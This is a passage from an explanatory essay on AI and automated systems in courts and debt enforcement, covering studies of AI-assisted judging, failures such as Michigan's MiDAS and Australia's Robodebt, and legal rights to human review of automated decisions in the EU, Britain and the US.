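American judges are also experimenting with AI. More than 60% of federal judges surveyed had used it at work, but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). In February 2026, about six civil judges in Los Angeles began using an AI tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

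These tools should be judged against the errors courts make without them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment to companies that buy old debts. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so its staff have to check the paperwork themselves, and they spend about four minutes on each case. The audit found that 4% of the judgments should never have been granted, 10% were for too much money, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment was granted.

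Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the pages it relies on. They randomly divided 66 law students into two groups, gave one group the assistant, and asked everyone to review 12 cases. On average, the unaided students judged about 88% of requirements correctly, while the aided students judged about 94% correctly and were a quarter faster. The assistant alone scored about 93%, so the students added little to its accuracy, though they caught most of its mistakes.

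The researchers also replaced defendants' names with names that people associate with different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

The requirement that the company prove it owns the debt matters particularly for property. Six of the reviews had a defect in the chain of ownership, and the students caught three of them with the assistant and three without it. Six is too few for a firm conclusion, but the assistant helped much more with finding dates and balances than with tracing ownership.

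The largest experiment took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to one of three groups. The first got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and general training, and the third got general training alone. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3% more cases a year.

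Appeals fell slightly, which is reassuring, although many people who lose a case can't afford to appeal. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that a language model rated the trained judges' rulings better in 59% of comparisons, against 42% for judges without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers validated the ratings. Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and improve drafts, so the experiment supports giving judges AI assistants but doesn't test replacing judges.

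Models have done worse when they had to write a whole judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board. The models averaged 72% on factual correctness but under 40% on legal reasoning, and one written decision cited a provision that didn't exist. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so these scores probably understate what software can now do. But the judges who marked the exam also warned that a judgment could look legitimate until someone read it carefully, and that warning still applies to better models.

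### What sways an artificial judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, in which the researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent. In a later experiment on which state's law should apply to a dispute, models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges disagreed and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

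*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) also found that emotional stories have little effect when the rule is clear. In its tests of eight models on institutional decisions, the shift was −0.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An owner with a strong legal case should generally welcome software that isn't swayed by sympathy. But sympathetic facts can be legally relevant. A program that ignored a tenant's illness when deciding whether an eviction was reasonable could be misapplying English law.

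Good arguments sway language models acting as judges much more than sad stories do. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

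Good lawyers sway human judges too, and the experiment didn't measure by how much. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a model that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor litigants if both used equally good models, but the danger for a small owner is facing a company with a much better one.

Records of past decisions also have a large effect on how language models decide claims. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested refund and claim requests under policies such as eBay's guarantee. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, then gave the model each request alongside three near-copies with recorded decisions. Changing those decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate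 by 41.7 percentage points, though the request and the policy stayed the same. The effect on another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was 32.7 points.

In one example, a customer requested a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. DeepSeek approved the request in all six attempts when similar cases were marked as approved, and in none of six when they were marked as denied.

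The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower alongside strong claims than alongside weak ones, perhaps because a borderline claim looked worse by comparison. A customer's chances of approval could therefore depend on which old cases the search tool finds.

These results help explain why researchers disagree about how consistent models are. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree with one another much more than models do, whereas *Not ready for the bench* (2025) argues that models' legal interpretations are unstable and do not match human ones. Models can agree with one another on a question and still change their answers when the accompanying materials change.

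### Who gains from cheap decisions

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps £300 of a tenant's deposit, and the tenant has an 80% chance of winning it back, so the claim is worth £240 on average. If bringing it costs £250 in unrecoverable fees and time, a sensible tenant gives up, and a landlord who knows this has little reason to pay. If it costs £20, the tenant would sue, so the landlord will probably pay first. Lowering the cost of adjudication can therefore protect even people who never bring a claim.

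Automation also makes it cheaper to bring bad claims. Worledge and colleagues note that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases. If 94% of defendants still don't respond, a faster court could order more people to pay debts they don't owe. The savings help both creditors and defendants only if the court spends some of them checking uncontested claims.

The party that writes the contract may also choose the decision-maker. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall and colleagues (2025) promote Arbitrus, their private AI arbitrator, as "Corporate America's dream". They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are selling the product, so their claim about its quality needs independent testing. Even at $10,000, arbitration would cost too much for a dispute over a lamp or a deposit unless the company pays.

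A company with thousands of old disputes could run them through several systems and pick the one that favoured it most often, while a customer with one dispute could not. The choice would matter, because *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reported clear differences in how well five models matched the official outcomes of 259 disputed bets from the prediction market Polymarket. The AAA's system is opt-in, which protects both sides if they agree to it after the dispute begins. It would protect a homeowner much less if the consent were buried in a builder's standard contract.

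Having a person approve software's decisions protects owners only if that person sometimes rejects them. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews an experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, though this figure doesn't show whether they were right to depart from them the other 30% of the time.

A single system can also repeat one error in every similar case. Suppose 1,000 sellers each have a dispute over whether a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep proves delivery, and the correct answer is that it does. If many human adjudicators decide the cases and each has a one-in-three chance of getting this wrong, about 333 sellers lose. If a single consistent model with the same chance of error decides them, either all 1,000 sellers lose or none do. The experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that if the operator then stores the model's decisions as examples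 for future cases, the error could persist after the model is replaced.

A repeated error is easier to spot than 333 scattered ones, and the operator can correct it for all future cases at once. But the correction may not help sellers who have already lost. Courts rarely reopen a final judgment just because a later case shows that the judge got the law wrong, and a private platform may have promised only an appeal within a fixed number of days.

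## Automated seizure, debt collection and policing

eBay can enforce a decision by changing an account balance, but someone who wins in court usually has to wait for other people to collect the money or clear the building. Sometimes those people refuse.

### Refusals in Chicago and the farm states

In October 2008, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, stopped evicting people from homes in foreclosure. His deputies had kept arriving to evict a borrower and finding tenants instead. Many had paid their rent and never received notice that their landlord wasn't paying the mortgage, according to ABA Journal's *We Won't Evict Unless You Do Your Job, Illinois Sheriff Tells Lenders*. In *Testimony of Thomas J. Dart*, Dart (2008) told a Senate committee that his office was on course to evict 4,500 families over foreclosures that year, compared with 1,771 when he took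 office two years earlier.

Judges had ordered these evictions, and Dart conceded that he might be in contempt of court, according to the Daily Herald's *Cook Co. sheriff to stop foreclosure evictions*. He wanted lenders to swear that whoever lived in a home had received the required notice. Meanwhile, he kept evicting tenants who hadn't paid their own rent, so ordinary landlords weren't affected. He resumed foreclosure evictions within two weeks, after getting assurances about new procedures, but said he would stop again if he had to, according to the ABA Journal's *Reversing Course, Illinois Sheriff Will Evict Residents of Foreclosures*. In 2010 he stopped foreclosure evictions again for three lenders with faulty paperwork. These lenders accounted for a third of the county's 3,700 eviction orders a year, according to HousingWire.

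Dart's deputies had noticed something missing from the court files, but in 2008 he stopped foreclosure evictions for every lender, including those that had notified everyone properly.

Farmers had resisted foreclosure much more forcefully in the early 1930s, after crop prices collapsed. At "penny auctions", neighbours crowded round the sale of an indebted farmer's goods, bid a few cents for each lot and scared off anyone who offered more. They then gave everything back to the farmer. One sale in Madison County, Nebraska, in 1931 raised $5.35. In April 1933, farmers in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged Judge Charles Bradley from his courtroom and put a rope round his neck because he wouldn't promise to stop foreclosures, but they let him live. Iowa's governor sent in the National Guard to put down the resistance. North Dakota's governor, William Langer, used his National Guard that year to stop foreclosure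 sales.

Many US states passed laws to delay foreclosures. Minnesota's law let courts give borrowers more time to save their property if they paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). *Changing the Rules* (2008), by the economist David Wheelock, found that such laws reduced farm foreclosures in the short run but seem to have made loans scarcer and more expensive for later borrowers. The laws therefore helped some farmers keep their land partly at the expense of lenders and other farmers.

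Enforcers who are free to refuse an unjust order may also refuse to protect owners they despise. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921, a white mob burned more than 1,000 homes in a Black neighbourhood. The Black owners still had title to their land, but a state commission reported in 2001 that the city's police, who should have defended it, had deputised some of the men in the mob.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes enforcement discretion as both a practical necessity and a deep weakness. No agency can pursue every breach of the law, so someone has to choose which to pursue, and may choose badly.

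### Freezing debtors' assets in China

Chinese courts can find and freeze much of a debtor's property remotely, through an online system that dates from 2014. According to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025), when a creditor applies to enforce a judgment, the court sends the debtor a notice and an order to disclose all assets, and must also search for assets through the system on its own initiative. Before judgment, however, most courts expect the claimant to say where the defendant's assets are.

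Any court in China can send a search or a freeze through the Supreme People's Court to a bank's head office, according to *The IT Construction in the Chinese Courts to Improve the Quality*, from Vietnam's Ministry of Justice. According to a 2026 guide by the Chinese law firm Global Law Office, the court can freeze bank deposits and transfer them, but it usually has to determine a price for other assets, such as a flat or a car, and auction them. If the search finds nothing, the guide says, officials normally visit the debtor's address, restrict the debtor's spending and suspend the case until assets turn up.

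Judges order the freezes, so software mostly carries out decisions that people have made. The courts first had to persuade banks to let them do more than look at accounts. *Top court seeks ways to force verdict compliance* (Cao, 2018) reported that judges could find and freeze savings, but that the Supreme People's Court was still seeking a quick way for them to withdraw the money.

By the end of 2018, the system connected the courts to more than 3,900 banks and 16 other agencies, according to China Daily. It had helped freeze 413.6 billion yuan in about 60 million cases, an average of about 6,850 yuan, or $1,000, per case. The average is low partly because some debtors have little or no money to freeze.

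The amounts are now much larger. The Supreme People's Court told the national legislature in March 2026 that courts had closed 10.5 million enforcement cases in 2025, up by more than 15%, and had recovered 2.2 trillion yuan (roughly $316 billion). But creditors aren't necessarily paid when a case closes. For the first half of 2025, GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025) relayed an official "completion rate" of 41.96% and an "enforcement rate" of 54.38%. These figures probably mean that courts fully enforced 42% of cases and collected 54% of the money due. So even with a nationwide search system, a creditor who wins in court is far from certain to be paid in full.

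Since 2013 the courts have also put pressure on debtors by publishing a list of people who defy judgments, with their names and partly hidden identity numbers. The courts bar them from buying air and high-speed rail tickets. Courts added 2.457 million entries to the list in 2024 and removed 2.821 million, according to Zhitong Finance (2025). The list shrank that year for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025), and it shrank by another 5.2% in 2025.

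The list of debtors may be shorter because more people are paying. The Supreme People's Court says that voluntary compliance with civil judgments rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025. But the list is also shorter partly because courts use it more leniently. They keep debtors off it if they really have no assets, and give others a grace period if they seem willing and able to repay eventually. A court in Anhui let an indebted food supplier stay in business, and the company repaid 9 million yuan on time.

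A determined debtor can still evade the network. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor named Gu who knew that his bank account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his WeChat account. He made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each and took 25 trips abroad. A court eventually convicted him, one of 4,461 people whom Chinese courts punished in 2025 for refusing to comply with judgments.

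It is harder to find out how often courts freeze the wrong account, but Chinese police have published figures on the accounts they freeze in criminal investigations. Since 2025, during a campaign against improper treatment of businesses, they have changed or lifted freezes on 199,000 accounts and released 8.98 billion yuan (Ji (2026), in *公安部:累计查纠涉企执法问题5.7万个 解除查封财物价值13.8亿元*). Some of those freezes may have been justified when officers imposed them, but the average of about 45,000 yuan released per account is enough to stop a small firm from paying its staff.

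### Deductions from Danish wages

Denmark's debt collection agency, Gældsstyrelsen, collects unpaid taxes, fines and other debts to public bodies. It can take them from wages through the electronic tax card that tells an employer how much tax to deduct. Software calculates a percentage based on the debtor's income. After the agency notifies the debtor, the employer's payroll system deducts the extra amount along with the tax, so nobody has to visit the debtor or persuade the employer.

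Private creditors in Denmark, such as a landlord owed rent, can't attach a debtor's future wages. This method, the most convenient form of enforcement, is available only when the state collects debts owed to public bodies.

Faulty automated collection can also harm creditors, as it did with an earlier Danish system called EFI. EFI began operating in 2013 and was supposed to choose and carry out collection measures for many kinds of public debt. In September 2015 the government shut down its automatic collection because lawyers had found that it was collecting some debts unlawfully, including debts too old to enforce. A replacement took years to build. Meanwhile, unpaid debts grew to more than 100 billion kroner, and public bodies with valid claims had to wait for their money.

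### False debts in Michigan and Australia

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud. MiDAS compared the earnings people reported when they claimed benefits with the quarterly earnings employers reported. It could spread the quarterly figure evenly over all 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, the calculation showed $500 for every week, including the eight when they earned nothing and claimed benefits.

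The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could make a finding of fraud without anyone on staff looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits with interest and pay a penalty of up to four times the amount. A supposed overpayment of $2,000 could therefore become a debt of $10,000 before interest. The agency collected these debts by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

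The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings. It reported in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made entirely by software were wrong. Staff had been involved in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The agency hadn't assigned cases at random, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate suggests that many staff did little more than accept what the software had found.

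By then the agency had repaid about $21 million. It had taken Grant Bauserman's tax refunds in June 2015 and accepted about three months later that he hadn't committed fraud. He sued, and the state fought the case for seven years before agreeing in 2022 to a $20 million settlement for people whose money the agency had taken. The settlement left out many victims because they had missed a six-month deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court had at least ruled that the deadline ran from the day the agency took the money, rather than the day it sent a notice the claimant might never have seen.

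Australia's welfare agency made much the same mistake on a larger scale. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, it estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing the annual income in their tax records by 26.

Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed the benefit for 13 fortnights with no income was entitled to the full amount. But averaging the year's earnings gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the agency calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each fortnight of the claim and demands A$5,200.

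Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by asking employers for payroll records. At its peak, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they failed, the agency could reduce their later benefits, take their tax refunds or pass the debt to private collectors.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme would need new legislation. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal, but it applied the ruling only to that one person and kept using the method for everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

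The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each. The government began refunding the money in 2020, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

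The averaging in MiDAS and Robodebt required nothing that people would now call AI. A good language model would probably notice that a person had changed jobs mid-year, and might ask for the missing payslips. That would prevent many false debts, but it wouldn't have stopped officials who went ahead despite legal advice against the scheme. Both agencies could take the money first, and the person who had lost it then had to find the evidence, the time and often a lawyer to get it back.

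### Police machines and locked doors

Police forces in 2026 use machines mainly to watch and find people. Speed cameras generate fines with little police involvement. Number-plate readers alert officers to stolen cars, which directly helps the owners. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone who matches. The force attributed 962 arrests to these cameras in the year to September 2025. Some American police departments send drones to emergency calls so officers can see what is happening before they arrive.

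Police mostly use robots to inspect suspicious objects or enter buildings where an armed person may be hiding, usually with an officer operating them from a distance. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot to deliver the explosive that killed a gunman, but people chose the target and set off the charge.

Evicting someone is much harder to automate, because an electronic lock can keep out a tenant who has gone to work but can't remove one who stays in. In the Chinese province of Hubei, more than 100 court officers, together with police and firefighters, cleared a 12,000-square-metre factory for a creditor whose case had been stuck for years, according to Zeng, Wang and Cai (2026). China's network can freeze the bank account of a company that won't leave a building, but people still have to open the doors, deal with anyone inside and move the machinery. In a home, they may also find a sick person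 or a child whom nobody mentioned in court.

### If almost every rule were enforced

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI could remove most of the practical limits on enforcement. Officials now detect and punish only some breaches of the law because they have limited time and attention. Very large numbers of AI agents, working much faster than people, could discover and penalise even minor breaches. Kolt calls this "perfect enforcement", a phrase the internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain used in 2008, and thinks it would probably worsen people's relationship with the law.

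His main worry is that people could no longer resist unjust laws, including through civil disobedience. They might also find it harder to reform the law, since someone who breaks a rule to challenge it could be penalised before a court hears the argument. The farm foreclosures give some support to this view. If the banks of 1933 had been able to empty farmers' accounts and disable their tractors remotely, as some lenders can now disable cars, there would have been no auction for the neighbours to disrupt. State legislatures might have felt less urgency to delay foreclosures by law.

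Complete enforcement could also help to get bad laws repealed. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get such laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. When officials ignore most breaches, influential people can tolerate a bad law because it seldom affects them. Complete enforcement would give them a reason to complain. But this works only if the law affects people whom politicians listen to. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of voters and still took four years to stop, probably because most of them were poor and many believed that they owed the money.

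Kolt also expects that governments may let AI agents decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. That would be quite different from perfect enforcement, because the agents would have the kind of discretion Dart had. Whether they used it to protect tenants would depend on what they had learned to value and who controlled them.

Incomplete enforcement is often just a loss for an owner or creditor. If Chinese courts collect 54% of the money due, a judgment for 100,000 yuan is worth about 54,000 yuan on average, before costs. Raising the rate to 90% would add 36,000 yuan. Many of the people who would benefit aren't rich. Chinese courts helped workers recover 24.12 billion yuan in unpaid wages in 2025 (Zhu and Finder, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*). Debtors who can pay may also do so sooner if they expect a court to find their money.

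Fuller enforcement would also mean collecting on more wrong judgments. In the Los Angeles audit of judgments for debt buyers, 4% should never have been granted, or 40 in every 1,000. If creditors can collect on half of all judgments, they get money they are owed in 480 cases and take money from people who never owed it in 20. If they can collect on all of them, those numbers rise to 960 and 40.

Most people would probably accept that exchange if a wrongly accused debtor could get the money back within a week. It looks much worse if repayment takes years, as it did for some people in Michigan and Australia.

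Legislators could also make an automated system more lenient, for example by protecting a minimum income or delaying every eviction in winter. Such rules would apply to everyone, including people whom a local sheriff disliked. But legislators can only write exceptions for problems they foresee. A rule protecting tenants in foreclosed homes would have done little for those in Cook County if the software had relied on the lenders' paperwork, which often didn't show that they lived there.

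## The right to have a human review an automated decision

Sheriff Dart could stop evictions because courts relied on his deputies to carry out eviction orders. Where software does that work, legislators can bring a person back into the process by creating a right to human review, in which someone with authority to change an automated decision reconsiders it. European, British and American law each contain some version of this right, but many owners don't have it.

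### Scores and explanations in EU law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that stopped courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

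Under the exceptions in Article 22, a company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A government can also authorise automated decisions by law, and the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples. Such a law must contain suitable safeguards. The preamble lists human intervention among them, but the article doesn't require it in this case.

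A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve automated decisions without properly reviewing them. As Rijo notes, European regulators' guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". In 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had dismissed drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had checked the cases, but the court found that their role in some of the decisions was little more than symbolic.

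Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerned a woman in Germany who couldn't get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. A German court noted that this could leave her with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

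The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* But a bank that treats a score as one factor among several may still avoid the ban, and the bank itself holds the evidence of how closely it follows the score.

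In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her credit as too weak. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret has to take the claim to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

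For example, a bank might tell a customer that it freezes accounts at a score of 40, that her score reached 46, and that her score would have been 25 without two transfers to a new recipient. She could then explain the transfers by producing invoices from the recipient, a builder.

### Delays in Brussels and looser rules in Britain

The EU's AI Act adds rules for software it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design this software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), override its output and stop it. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the software's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human made the final decision, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision.

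The high-risk list includes credit-scoring software but excludes software for detecting financial fraud. People whose accounts are frozen because of a fraud score will therefore often get no help from either article.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, just before most of those rules were due to apply. The new date for credit scoring and other listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay covers Article 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the provisions that define a high-risk system are also delayed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

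The European Commission has separately proposed amending the GDPR to make clear that a company may automate a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) contains the wording. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The Commission has a point, since a human could make almost any of these decisions, and a strict reading of "necessary" would leave little of the exception. But a looser reading would let a bank automate account freezes simply because it was cheaper.

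An early compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the member states and Parliament agree on a text.

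Britain has already changed its version of this right. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies have generally been free to automate significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards are much like the EU's. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A customer whose account is frozen can therefore ask a British bank for much the same things as before, but the bank no longer has to show that it needed to automate the decision.

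### American hearings before a seizure

The US Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of property without "due process of law". Margarita Fuentes, who brought *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), had bought a stove and a stereo from Firestone in instalments. She stopped paying during a dispute over repairs to the stove, with about $200 still owed. Firestone filled in court forms, and a deputy sheriff took both items the same day, before she was notified of the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held by four votes to three that she should have had a chance to be heard first. It allowed exceptions for unusual emergencies, such as contaminated food.

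The Court extended this protection to owners who keep possession. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man suing Brian Doehr for assault got a judge to place a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's home based on a five-sentence statement. Doehr could still live there, but an attachment makes a house hard to sell or borrow against. The Court weighed his interest in the house, the risk of a mistake, how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and the claimant's interest in acting first. It ruled for Doehr, partly because a judge can learn very little about who will win from one side's account of a fight. By the same reasoning, an immobilisation can require a hearing even though title doesn't change hands.

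These cases restrain only the state and people who use its officials. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), the Court held that a warehouse company was not acting for the state when it proposed to sell a customer's stored belongings over unpaid charges, even though a statute permitted the sale. A bank that freezes an account because of its own fraud score is usually not acting for the state either. Fuentes had a right to a hearing because Firestone needed a deputy sheriff to fetch the stove. If Firestone had been able to switch the stove off remotely, as car lenders can now do with cars, she would probably have had no constitutional right to a hearing.

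### Companies and other owners without the right

The GDPR protects "data subjects", the living people whom personal data is about. A landlord who owns three flats personally is a data subject, but if the landlord owns them through a company and software freezes the company's account, there may be no right to a human review. The landlord might argue that the software also scored them personally, but would first need to find out what data it used.

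American due process protects companies. In *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975), a creditor got a court clerk to freeze a company's bank account over a claimed debt of $51,279. The Supreme Court struck down the procedure because it didn't provide for a judge or an early hearing. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects companies' property, as in the Livorno case, but a company normally has to go through the national courts before it can apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

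EU law entitles businesses that sell through online platforms to a statement of reasons when a platform suspends them and, on larger platforms, to an internal complaints procedure. The Council's February draft would repeal the regulation containing these rules but keep the rules in force until 2032 at the latest. They do not help a company whose bank has frozen its account.

### A frozen account under each set of rules

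Suppose a bank's software freezes a woman's personal account on a Friday evening because of a fraud score from an outside firm. No employee is involved. She has €20,000 in the account and a mortgage payment due in ten days. The table shows what she could ask for, assuming that no law prevents the bank from explaining the freeze. The last row covers a different kind of freeze, which a court orders at the request of someone suing her, before the case is decided.

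| Type of freeze | What she can demand | From whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a bank in the EU | Review by a person and an explanation of the score | The bank, and the scoring firm if the bank draws strongly on its score | One month, or up to three if the request is complex |
| By a bank in Britain | Review by a person and information about the decision | The bank | One month, or up to three |
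| By a bank in the US | The name of any consumer reporting agency whose report the bank used, and a check of the entries she disputes | The bank, then the agency | Usually 30 days for the check |
| By a US court order before judgment | A hearing before a judge | The court | Normally before the freeze, or promptly afterwards in an emergency |

None of the first three deadlines would save the mortgage payment. They limit how long the bank or agency can take to respond, but not how long the freeze can last. In Europe and Britain, she could also complain under payment services rules, which normally require the bank to answer within 15 working days. British customers, including small businesses, can then go to the free Financial Ombudsman Service. To get the money within ten days, she would probably need a bank that chose to hurry or an urgent court order.

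If the bank suspects money laundering, it may commit an offence by explaining the freeze. From July 2027, new EU money-laundering rules will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses software to decide whether to keep a customer. Customers will be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights will not cover any report the bank has made to the authorities.

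Rijo reports that California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They will probably do little for her even if she lives in the state, because its privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy rules.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, while others emphasise officials' freedom to disregard it or require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who approved its output.

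In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of these ratings wrong on purpose. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

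Chatbots can also mislead people. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant set up to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. Participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the assistant was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They had no special training and little at stake, so a bank's fraud analysts might do better.

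Human reviewers do better in other studies. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the largest with 1,345 civil servants. Participants got the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm. People may defer to any source that seems competent, in which case replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

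In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides.

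The hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the score. The law students who reviewed Los Angeles debt cases with an AI assistant also caught most of its mistakes, and they had the creditor's documents. Michigan's unemployment staff, by contrast, took part in thousands of fraud determinations that the agency later found to be wrong. Green's evidence is therefore strongest against reviewers who see little besides the machine's answer, and it doesn't show that people can never catch the machine's mistakes.

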